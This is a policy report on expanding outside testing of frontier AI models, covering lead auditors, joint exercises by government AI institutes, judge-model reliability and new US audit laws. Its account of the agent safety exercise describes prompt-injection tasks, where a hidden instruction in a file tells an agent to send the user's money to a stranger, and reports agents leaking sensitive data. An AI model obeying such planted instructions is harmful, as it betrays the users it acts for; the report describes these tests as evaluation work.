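Organizations can share specialists without forming a consortium. A developer signs one agreement with a lead auditor, which hires other evaluators for the parts it cannot do itself. A lead auditor that understands company governance might hire SecureBio for biology tests and a security firm for hacking tests. The developer deals only with the lead auditor, which combines the findings into one report.

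Using a lead auditor saves the developer more negotiation than it saves everyone else. In the earlier example of five developers and six evaluators, the developers need only five agreements if each has one lead auditor. But if any evaluator may lead and hire any of the others, the evaluators also need up to 15 contracts among themselves, for a total of up to 20. That is fewer than the 30 needed if every developer contracts with every evaluator, but more than the 11 needed with a central body. The evaluators can reuse their contracts for later models if developers accept the same subcontractors and confidentiality terms.

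A looser arrangement is also easier to change, because the lead auditor can replace a subcontractor that has a security problem without closing a consortium. However, if every lead auditor hires the same two virologists, the field still depends on two people, and their mistakes can affect every developer.

The lead auditor also gains a good deal of influence. It chooses the subcontractors, decides how much time they get, and may soften their findings to protect its relationship with the developer. A specialist several contracts away from the developer may find it harder to ask for better access. These problems are manageable if each specialist signs its own part of the report, can publish a disagreement, and can question the developer's staff directly.

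Having a lead auditor subcontract specialized work is probably the quickest form of sharing to set up, because it needs only one willing developer and a few contracts. Subcontractors should get security clearance from the developer in advance, since a test window of four or five days leaves no time to arrange it. The case for a consortium is stronger when evaluators need to compare several companies or warn them all about the same problem, because a lead auditor hired by one developer may have no right to tell the others what it found.

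## Government institutes running joint tests

Several governments have their own institutes for evaluating AI models. Like private evaluators, these institutes can divide a set of tests among themselves, repeat the same test to see whether their results agree, or accept another institute's result and skip the test.

Government institutes can save testing capacity by dividing tests among themselves, but only if they accept each other's results. Suppose five institutes each want to know about a model's risks in the same five areas, and each test takes four tester-weeks. If every institute runs every test, they need 100 tester-weeks. If each tests one area, they need 20, plus another 10 if each institute spends half a tester-week checking each of the other four reports. But an institute that doesn't trust those reports has to run the four tests itself, which takes another 16 tester-weeks. Repeating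 a test uses capacity, but it can show whether the institutes should accept each other's results.

### The International Network's first two exercises

The International Network has run three joint exercises. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, lists three public benchmarks: school math problems, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, and a multilingual test in 14 languages. The members knew that at least the math and reading tests were probably too easy. They wanted to learn how to run tests together, so their experts met every week.

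On the math problems, the initial scores ranged from 89.9% in Singapore to 96.4% in the United States, although all three institutes had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. The gap came from differences in how their software extracted the answers and how much the model was allowed to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, and its institute might never have noticed the problem if it had run the test alone.

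The reading test produced a wider gap, with scores of 82.7 for the American institute, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. The institutes had deliberately used different prompts. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent more time improving their instructions. An institute that accepts another's score also accepts the elicitation behind it, so one that accepted the British score would have rated the model more than nine points lower than the Americans did.

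Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, in February 2025, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), they examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. One judge model and people scored the conversational tests. Participants later recommended hiding the judge model's verdicts from the people labeling the same answers, to avoid influencing them.

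### The third exercise

In July 2025, the same nine participants moved on to testing AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the Network's largest exercise so far. Singapore led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and the United Kingdom led tests of hacking.

The leakage and fraud tests consisted of 156 tasks, most of them adapted from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, including some on phishing. An agent could face any of these situations:

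- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes only if it refuses outright.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails and it doesn't refuse the user's request.
- A user makes a harmless request that is unclear or risky, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it finishes the task safely or asks for clarification.

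Participants translated the tasks and the agents' simulated tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran the main tests on two unnamed models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). It then sent the results to the other institutes, where people labeled the transcripts in their own languages.

In English, Model A passed 57% of the tasks and Model B 24%, for an average of about 40%. Across all nine languages, they averaged about 46% and 23%. English was slightly ahead overall, but not for every model or type of task. The institutes ran each task only once per model and language, so a 40% pass rate on 156 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about eight points. Hindi's overall rate was three points below English's, which could easily be chance.

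Agents failed a task if they behaved dangerously, refused a harmless request or could not work the tools, so a 40% pass rate does not mean that they behaved dangerously 60% of the time. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in technical failures. Lack of skill can also make a model look safer. Model B did eight points better in Farsi than in English on the tasks about sensitive information. The Canadian team suspected that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, not more cautious. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

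According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the best pass rates for any combination of model and risk were about 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier conversational exercise. This suggests that safe behavior is harder to secure in agents than in chatbots. But the two exercises used different models and tasks, so the gap does not measure how much harder it is.

### Judge models and human labels

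Two judge models also scored the transcripts. On average, Model C disagreed with the human labels on about 23% of tasks and Model D on about 28%, mostly because the judges were too lenient. In one case, both judges rated moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another, a judge wrote that the agent had begun a harmful task but still scored the transcript as an outright refusal.

The disagreement rate also varied by language, from 15% to 36% for Model C and from 23% to 41% for Model D. It was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In Mandarin Chinese, both judges were stricter than people. Evaluators can correct a judge's count if they know its error rates, but here they would need separate human labels for each language.

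Human labels also have problems, because labelers apply different standards. For example, participants disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Some also preferred to give a definite pass or fail where others marked a transcript as impossible to assess.

Labeling also takes a lot of work. Testing two agents on 156 tasks in nine languages produces 2,808 transcripts. At 20 minutes each, one person would need more than 23 weeks to read them, and few institutes employ speakers of all nine languages. By dividing the work, the participants got a result that none of them could easily have produced alone.

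### Settings that save computing

For the hacking tests, the United Kingdom, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench's 40 tasks and on 79 easier puzzles from the Intercode benchmark. They ran each task ten times and varied one setting at a time. Institutes in Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyze the results.

Some of the findings could reduce the computing that later tests need. Raising the token limit per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off, so five attempts would have done nearly as well as ten. That would cut the number of attempts for each model and setting from 1,190 to 595. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may make better use of a large token limit.

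The transcripts also exposed faults in the tests. One Intercode task referred to a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. These faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

### What the exercises add to capacity

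Seah and colleagues say they mainly aimed to study how to test agents, not to measure particular models. They do not name the models, so a regulator or customer cannot use the results to decide about any of them. The full report appeared about six months after the exercise, too late to inform a release.

The third exercise therefore added almost nothing to the coverage of frontier models. It will increase testing capacity only if the institutes can later run their own tests faster because they already know which settings matter and which tasks are broken. Language coverage is a partial exception, since other evaluators could reuse the translated tasks on models they are allowed to name.

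The British and American institutes came closer to adding coverage in 2024, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. These were named frontier models, and developers could still act on the findings. Both models are now far behind the frontier, so the tests matter mainly as a precedent. They showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased model together, which can save the developer from supporting two separate evaluations in the same short period.

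The American institute did not take part in the second or third exercise, but the hacking tests in the third used a version of Cybench that it had built.

### Singapore and South Korea's study of data leaks

The third exercise had suggested that agents often mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is trying to trick them. Singapore and South Korea followed up in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes tests of three agents on 12 routine office, customer service and personal tasks. In one task, the agent prepares two new employees for their jobs using files from the people they are replacing. It has to pass on what the newcomers need and leave out sensitive material.

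The institutes agreed on the scenarios, but each built its own software and ran all the tests. In Korea's version, the agent had a tool for asking a simulated user questions. Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the user. A failure that appears in both versions is less likely to come from a fault in one institute's software. This approach takes more labor than a single test because two teams have to build and run everything.

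Baek and colleagues also scored skill and safety separately, whereas the pass rates in the third exercise did not distinguish between them. Each task had between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email contained an API key, a secret code that gives software access to a service. If the agent never sent the email, the institutes left that criterion out of the safety score instead of counting it as a pass, and they recorded how often this happened. The record matters because an agent that gave up early could earn a high safety score from the few criteria that still applied.

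None of the three agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely. Agents that finished a task often opened information they did not need or sent it to the wrong people. The study had 12 tasks, so it gives only a rough idea of how common such failures are.

### Advice for private evaluators

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for third-party evaluators, especially new ones, and explains how to choose an existing benchmark, run it and look for errors. Its recommendations include starting with a small run, keeping full logs, and comparing the judge model's scores with human ones on a sample.

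The guide also warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. It suggests exploring with two to five questions and, as a rule of thumb, tuning the prompts on 70–80% of the set and reserving the other 20–30% for the final score. This works for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but on Cybench it would leave only 8 to 12 tasks, too few for a precise score. Evaluators will need another way to separate tuning from testing for small sets of long tasks.

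The guide does not cover most of the hardest external tests, including tests of agents, questioning by experts, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave or whether it helps people do harmful things. A new evaluator could learn from it how to run a basic screen, but not how to repeat SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Network also leaves open what evaluators should do first when they are short of money or staff. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the recommendation of France's institute that evaluators start by deciding which results would change someone's decision, then run light tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. The Network plans to cover agents in later guidance.

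### Accepting another institute's result

Common methods make it easier for one institute to rely on another's results. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) reports that the members agree evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat a test. The members also want each evaluation described separately, including how elicitation was done. In the 2024 reading test, that description would have explained why the American score was so much higher.

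The members have not agreed to accept each other's findings about a model in place of their own tests. The third exercise came closest, because the other participants relied on Singapore's runs. But they could still read and label the transcripts themselves, which is much easier than trusting a finished report.

In the report's hacking results, Model E did worse at higher temperature settings and Model F hardly changed. The otherwise careful report swaps the two models in its list of key findings, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error. A reader who relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model. A mix-up between two anonymous models is unlikely to harm anyone, but a similar error about a model's skill with viruses could be serious.

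Confidentiality makes results harder to accept. Canada's institute favors openness but would withhold dangerous biological or hacking data and some methods of getting past safeguards. An institute may be unable to explain a test that relies on classified information, and developers' access agreements could prevent it from sharing transcripts with other governments.

Private test questions create the same difficulty. The American institute recently worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale keeps the questions private, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, so other institutes would have to obtain them or accept the American institute's result without checking it.

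Institutes could start by accepting results that are easy to check, such as scores on public benchmarks, and repeating a few at random. If the five institutes in the earlier example repeated one of their five tests, the total would rise from 30 tester-weeks to 34. That is still about a third of what they would need if each ran every test. The institute repeating the test would need access to the same version of the model, so the developer would have to agree to this before testing began.

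### Which audits governments should run

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine existing audit systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and radio devices. They use "audit" to cover tests of models as well as checks on companies.

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical when the risks are poorly understood, outsiders could suffer serious harm, the company's claims are expensive to check, or the information is sensitive.
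2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could build them efficiently. Private auditors become more attractive when there are many audits and none of them needs sensitive information.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

American regulators are heavily involved in checking aircraft, where an accident can kill many people and testing is difficult. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government supervises the auditors. There are too many devices for officials to examine each one, and a faulty device usually does less harm.

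Stein and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI and recommend that governments be directly involved in model tests that concern critical risks, require deep access and involve sensitive information. Under public oversight, private firms could run standard benchmarks and check companies' management and most of their security. This implies that government staff should not spend much time on public benchmarks, which made up most of the Network's exercises. However, those exercises were a way to learn, and the Network's guide may help private evaluators take over such work.

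The argument's main weakness is that the nine cases show who audits what, but not whether the arrangement works well. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume, based on earlier governance research, that good oversight mostly depends on matching the auditor to the risk. A badly designed system could survive for political reasons and still appear among their examples.

They also estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States could need hundreds of people for AI audits. They reached this estimate by scaling other regulators' auditing staff to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

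| Field | Public auditing staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |

The highest estimate is based on only 40 people, and the answer depends almost entirely on which field AI most resembles. Stein and colleagues call the figures rough and note that industry sales are also a poor guide to the amount of testing needed. A company can double its revenue without releasing another model.

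They also estimate that testing for one threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. At that rate, testing one model for the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice could take 48 people. Two such tests at once would occupy most of the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff.

### Access, politics and uneven skills

Governments can give their evaluators security clearances and access to classified knowledge about weapons or hacking, which private evaluators may never see. They also don't need fees from the companies they test, which avoids a conflict of interest that private evaluators can face. Stein and colleagues suggest financing institutes partly through industry fees, but if the law set those fees, a developer could not use them to punish an institute for a bad result.

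Developers can still punish an institute by refusing access. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Like private evaluators, institutes therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with developers. This weakens the comparison with aviation, where a manufacturer needs the regulator's approval. The European Union has more leverage because the AI Act places legal duties on developers.

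Politics can also affect an institute's work. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, which houses the American institute, says the institute takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also promises to keep advocating for American interests. A government can influence which models its institute tests and what it publishes, and other countries may hesitate to accept such an institute's findings about a rival's models. None of this shows that politics has changed a test result.

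The American institute has also changed its name twice since 2024, from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Frequent changes of direction make it harder for partners to plan several years of joint tests, though a new name does not necessarily change the daily work.

Members of the Network also differ in what they can contribute. Three institutes ran the tests in the first exercise. For the second, Australia drew on researchers from five outside organizations. In the third, Singapore ran the main leakage and fraud tests, three participants ran the hacking tests, and others supplied languages, new tasks and analysis. Some members probably could not take over a whole risk area, although these arrangements may partly reflect a sensible division of labor.

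If only two of the five institutes in the earlier example can run the tests, the work still takes 20 tester-weeks, but those two must supply ten each instead of four. They may not have that many people available before a release. Joint exercises can help by training the others, which was one of Singapore and South Korea's aims. Institutes could also lend each other staff for real tests. A visiting tester would learn the work while adding to the team, if the developer and the host government approved them in time.

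## Licensing commercial auditors

Governments can also leave testing to private firms and decide which ones are qualified. Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that an auditor or evaluator is competent. Supporters hope it will bring accounting, security and certification firms into a field that now depends heavily on a few nonprofits and government institutes.

### How accreditation could add testers

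A developer that wants an outside test can turn to METR or SecureBio because it already knows their work. But a new firm has trouble winning its first contract, since few buyers can judge whether its staff know how to bring out a model's abilities or inspect a company's safeguards.

Under accreditation, a specialized body assesses audit firms so that each buyer doesn't have to. It publishes rules on competence and independence, checks each applicant against them and lists the firms that pass. Buyers can then hire any firm on the list, even one they have never heard of. The body also inspects some of the firms' finished audits and withdraws approval from firms that did them badly. These inspections matter as much as the entry check, because a firm can assign its best people to the application and then leave the audits to trainees.

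Because licensing doesn't train anyone, it adds testers only if approved firms recruit people from other fields, such as accountants or cybersecurity specialists, instead of hiring from existing testing groups such as METR.

Firms also need to expect customers before they will train people for this work. California will approve auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois does require developers to hire an auditor, but it does not set up a body to approve auditors, which the market also needs.

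### California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization" (IVO). According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether applicants can assess a model's risks, employ people with enough technical skill, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

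The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds it must consider include false statements in audit reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO reports once a year on its standards, methods and any relevant funding changes. But SB 813 does not require the agency to conduct inspections of finished audits. Unless the agency adds them to its procedures, it may learn of bad work only when somebody complains.

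SB 813's definitions leave some doubt about whether an organization that only tests models can qualify as an IVO. An IVO must be an "AI auditor", which the bill defines as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under another clause, however, IVOs do not have to conduct compliance audits to register. The agency will probably have to settle this in its criteria, and a narrow reading would exclude some of the most experienced evaluators.

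SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework.

An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two standards for AI systems, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that version, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. Lawmakers replaced the commission with the agency and working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. They also dropped the two standards, so two IVOs could assess the same model by different methods and reach conclusions that a buyer cannot compare.

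### California's AB 1405

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of a model's hacking skills would probably fall outside the definition unless a state law required one.

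Registration mostly involves paperwork. An auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in 500 words or fewer, and a standard procedure that names the standards it applies. The agency can issue a registration number without checking the auditor's competence.

Registered auditors must assign people with the right skills, and they may not audit their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job at the company during the audit. An earlier version of the law would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the final version lets them start negotiating as soon as their part in the audit ends.

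The auditor gives its report to the audited company. The report must explain the limits of the audit, including any important gaps in access, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, and it can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. A company that received a lenient audit has little reason to complain, and outsiders may never see the report, so a complaint would most likely come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation.

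AB 1405 gives licensed accountants and accounting firms an easier route by treating them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's own standards. This should help accounting firms enter the market quickly. The agency refers accountants' violations to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. But the board's experience is in financial work, and it may struggle to judge whether an audit of an AI company overlooked a technical problem.

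Registration fees could be a burden for small evaluators. *AB 1405* (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2025) reports that the agency expected a 2025 version of the registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Under the final law, registration fees may not exceed the reasonable costs of running the program. If fees covered the whole estimate and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. With 500 auditors, each would pay $10,000 to $20,000. The state could set fees below cost, which would make sense while the market is small.

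Newsom also assembled a group of experts to advise on next steps. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that the group was due to recommend in November 2026 whether to require embedded evaluators at companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. The two laws cover neither issue. MLex (2026) describes them as a first step toward future audit requirements.

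### Required audits in Illinois

Illinois started by requiring audits through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, and a company that crosses the law's thresholds later has 90 days to comply. Under the interpretation in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law covers any developer whose models are available to users in the state, so it would apply well beyond Illinois.

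According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), an auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings.

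The developer chooses the auditor, so it makes the first judgment about the auditor's competence. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties give developers some reason to choose carefully, although $1 million is a small sum for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

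Auditors examine whether the developer has complied with the law, especially whether it follows its own published safety framework. DLA Piper (2026) reads the audit as covering only the Act's section on frameworks, while Latham & Watkins describes it as covering compliance with the whole Act. On either reading, an auditor could complete the audit without testing a model. For example, it might check whether the developer ran the biology tests it promised, but not repeat them.

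The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These rules protect secrets but slow the audit and make it harder for a second auditor to check its findings.

The report describes any material departures from the law, the reasons for them and how to improve. It also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, and names the people who did the audit. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Other auditors can therefore see at least some of the work, which AB 1405 does not ensure.

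| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Auditors with expertise in AI risk, skilled staff and independence from the company | Auditors that register, pay the fee and follow the conduct rules | Auditors with "demonstrated competence" and no financial interest in the developer |
| Who checks them | The Government Operations Agency, before designation | The same agency, after a complaint, or the accountancy board for accountants | The developer, when it hires them |
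| What they examine | The risks of an AI system, by methods they propose | Controls needed to comply with state law | The developer's compliance and internal controls |
| Who pays for the audit | The assessed company may pay | The audited company may pay | The developer |
| Must developers hire one? | No | No, unless another law requires an audit | Yes, every year |
| Key date | Criteria by January 2028 | Registration from January 2029 | Audits from January 2028 |

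When the first Illinois audits begin, California may have only just published its criteria for IVOs, and its registry could still be a year away. Illinois developers will therefore probably choose their first auditors without help from either.

### Federal plans and the White House accord

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have a federal center license independent verification organizations (IVOs), set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke their licenses. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The center would also receive and review the results of every audit without waiting for a complaint.

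The draft also calls for a broader audit than Illinois does. An IVO would assess whether a developer's safety framework is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it. Developers write their own frameworks, so auditing compliance alone gives them a reason to make vague promises. A company that promises "appropriate" testing can pass a compliance audit more easily than one that promises 20 business days of testing for each risk.

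Obernolte also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would write testing requirements into federal law. In September 2026, Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on it, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Their support makes the bill bipartisan, but it is still at an early stage, so firms have little reason to hire staff because of it yet.

Anthropic proposed something similar in its June 2026 policy framework, which the committee's analysis quotes. The framework would require developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator regularly and would have the government explore licensing evaluators. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, including whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. Reviewers would need to understand the models, which isn't necessary for much of a compliance audit.

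The White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, is voluntary, and a developer that dismisses its outside auditor faces no penalties comparable to those in Illinois. The accord's advantage is that companies can hire auditors under it well before 2028. But it gives an auditing firm only a weak reason to invest in training 50 people, because the firm's customers can withdraw their commitment.

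Every new requirement also risks duplicating work. Suppose ten developers each need an audit in three jurisdictions, and each audit takes 50 tester-weeks. Separate audits would take 1,500 tester-weeks. If one audit per developer served all three jurisdictions, with five extra tester-weeks for each of the other two, the total would fall to 600. California's agency must, where practicable, let companies reuse audits that satisfy similar rules, and Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own.

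### The authorization of Scale AI

In 2025, the American government institute authorized Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, as an outside evaluator. This was meant to avoid repeated tests by letting a developer have its model tested once and share the result with government institutes.

The clearest product so far is DualChem, the private set of chemistry questions. Other institutes can request the test, but they have not agreed to accept its results. The International Network's members do not yet rely on each other's findings, so a developer with a good result from Scale cannot count on a second government to waive its own test.

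Authorization also did not settle whether Scale was independent. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025, a few months after the authorization. Under the Illinois rule on financial interests, a stake like that would bar Scale from auditing Meta, though not Meta's competitors. An accreditation body has to keep checking ownership after it approves a firm, because a firm that meets the rules when it applies may break them months later.

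### Tiers, inspections and legal protection

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that the evaluation field set up an accreditation program with tiers of certification and endorsements for particular specialties. A small virology firm might earn an endorsement in biology without proving that it can audit a company's finances or computer security. A new firm could start in a low tier and take on harder audits as its record grew. This suits a field with few experts much better than a single license that demands every skill.

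Policymakers would create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues hope it would have the legitimacy of a public regulator and still change its rules as fast as private companies change their models. However, government approval of every standard could slow it down, so it may have to choose between legitimacy and speed.

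A body that checks auditors would need staff who know as much as the auditors do. If it repeated a tenth of the work in each of ten audits, and each audit took 50 tester-weeks, the checks would take another 50 tester-weeks in total, a little more than one person's working year. That seems a reasonable use of their time, given that California's laws provide for no routine inspections.

Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public studies of how many audits take place and how good they are. Buyers could use these studies to compare accredited firms, which they cannot do with only a list of approved names.

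Another proposal is "targeted safe harbors", legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing. Trying to break through a model's safeguards, for example, may violate the developer's terms of use, and a small organization might avoid the work for fear of a lawsuit. Only auditors that follow established best practices would qualify for protection. Brundage and colleagues also warn against a "liability gap", in which nobody would be responsible for a harm.

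Under an early version of SB 813, if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This would have given developers a strong reason to buy certification without any mandate. It would also have made lenient certifiers more valuable, because their certificates would have given developers the same protection in court as those from strict certifiers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

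### Would new firms make a difference?

Supporters have some grounds to expect new firms to enter. Accenture already works inside Anthropic as an embedded evaluator, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has a contributor from UL Solutions, a company that tests and certifies products. Latham & Watkins suggests that firms with experience in cybersecurity or algorithm audits could develop the necessary expertise by 2028. Clear rules would also address one of the industry's objections. When the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposed AB 1405 in 2025, they called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standards for audits and auditors.

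Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to shrink the pool of qualified auditors in the short term. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. Suppose 300 people now do this work and new rules disqualify a fifth of them. Licensed firms would have to bring in 60 capable newcomers to restore the original number. Specialty endorsements would reduce the loss, because a researcher could qualify for the technical part of an audit under a lead auditor who handled the rest.

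The Illinois mandate alone may be too small to attract many firms. If ten developers each needed 50 tester-weeks of auditing a year, the work would occupy about 11 full-time auditors. At $10,000 per tester-week, it would bring in $5 million a year, about as much as the lowest estimate for running California's registry. Large accounting firms might still enter early to build a reputation, or because they expect a federal law. If a federal law required two audits a year, each taking 100 tester-weeks like Apollo Research's pilot, the same ten developers would need about 43 full-time auditors.

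Those audits would compete with other tests for the same experts. If accountants and security firms could do 60% of each audit, such as reading records and checking who approved a release, the remaining 40% would still occupy about 17 existing full-time AI specialists in the federal example until new ones finished training. If these specialists came from METR or SecureBio, more companies would get audits but fewer models would get deep tests. New firms help most when they take over work that evaluators now do themselves, and least when the law creates work that only evaluators can do.

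Critics also doubt the quality of audits that companies buy to comply with the law. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 1405, is more worried about tests that companies stage to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Both could be right, because a strict law can prevent meaningless audits even if companies do no more than it requires.

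Licensing does little to reduce conflicts of interest as long as developers choose their own auditors. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. More licensed auditors could make the problem worse, since a developer with 20 firms to choose from is more likely to find a lenient one than a developer with two.

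In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use evaluators who control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access as the company's safety staff. This would partly address the problem of lenient auditors, because other groups could contradict their findings, but testing each company would take more of the evaluators' time.

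## What accreditation did to the supply of testers in medical devices and cloud security

Medical devices and cloud computing have relied on accredited private reviewers for years, so their record gives some idea of how licensing might affect AI testing. In the European Union, private firms called notified bodies certify medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets accredited firms do the main review of some lower-risk devices. Accredited assessors also examine cloud services for the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets those services for government use.

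### Notified bodies in the European Union

Manufacturers need a certificate from a notified body to sell all but the lowest-risk medical devices in the EU. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 restricted the supply of these certifiers by making them qualify again under stricter rules. At the same time, it raised demand for them by making manufacturers apply for new certificates for products they already sold.

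The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the European Commission funded, counted 39 notified bodies in April 2023 and 53 in March 2026. The count begins six years after the regulation, so it cannot show how many firms dropped out when the rules became stricter.

By the end of February 2026, manufacturers had filed 32,898 applications and notified bodies had issued 18,010 certificates. The gap of almost 15,000 is only a rough guide to the backlog, because nearly 10,000 applications were for changes to existing certificates, manufacturers withdrew some others, and one application can lead to several certificates.

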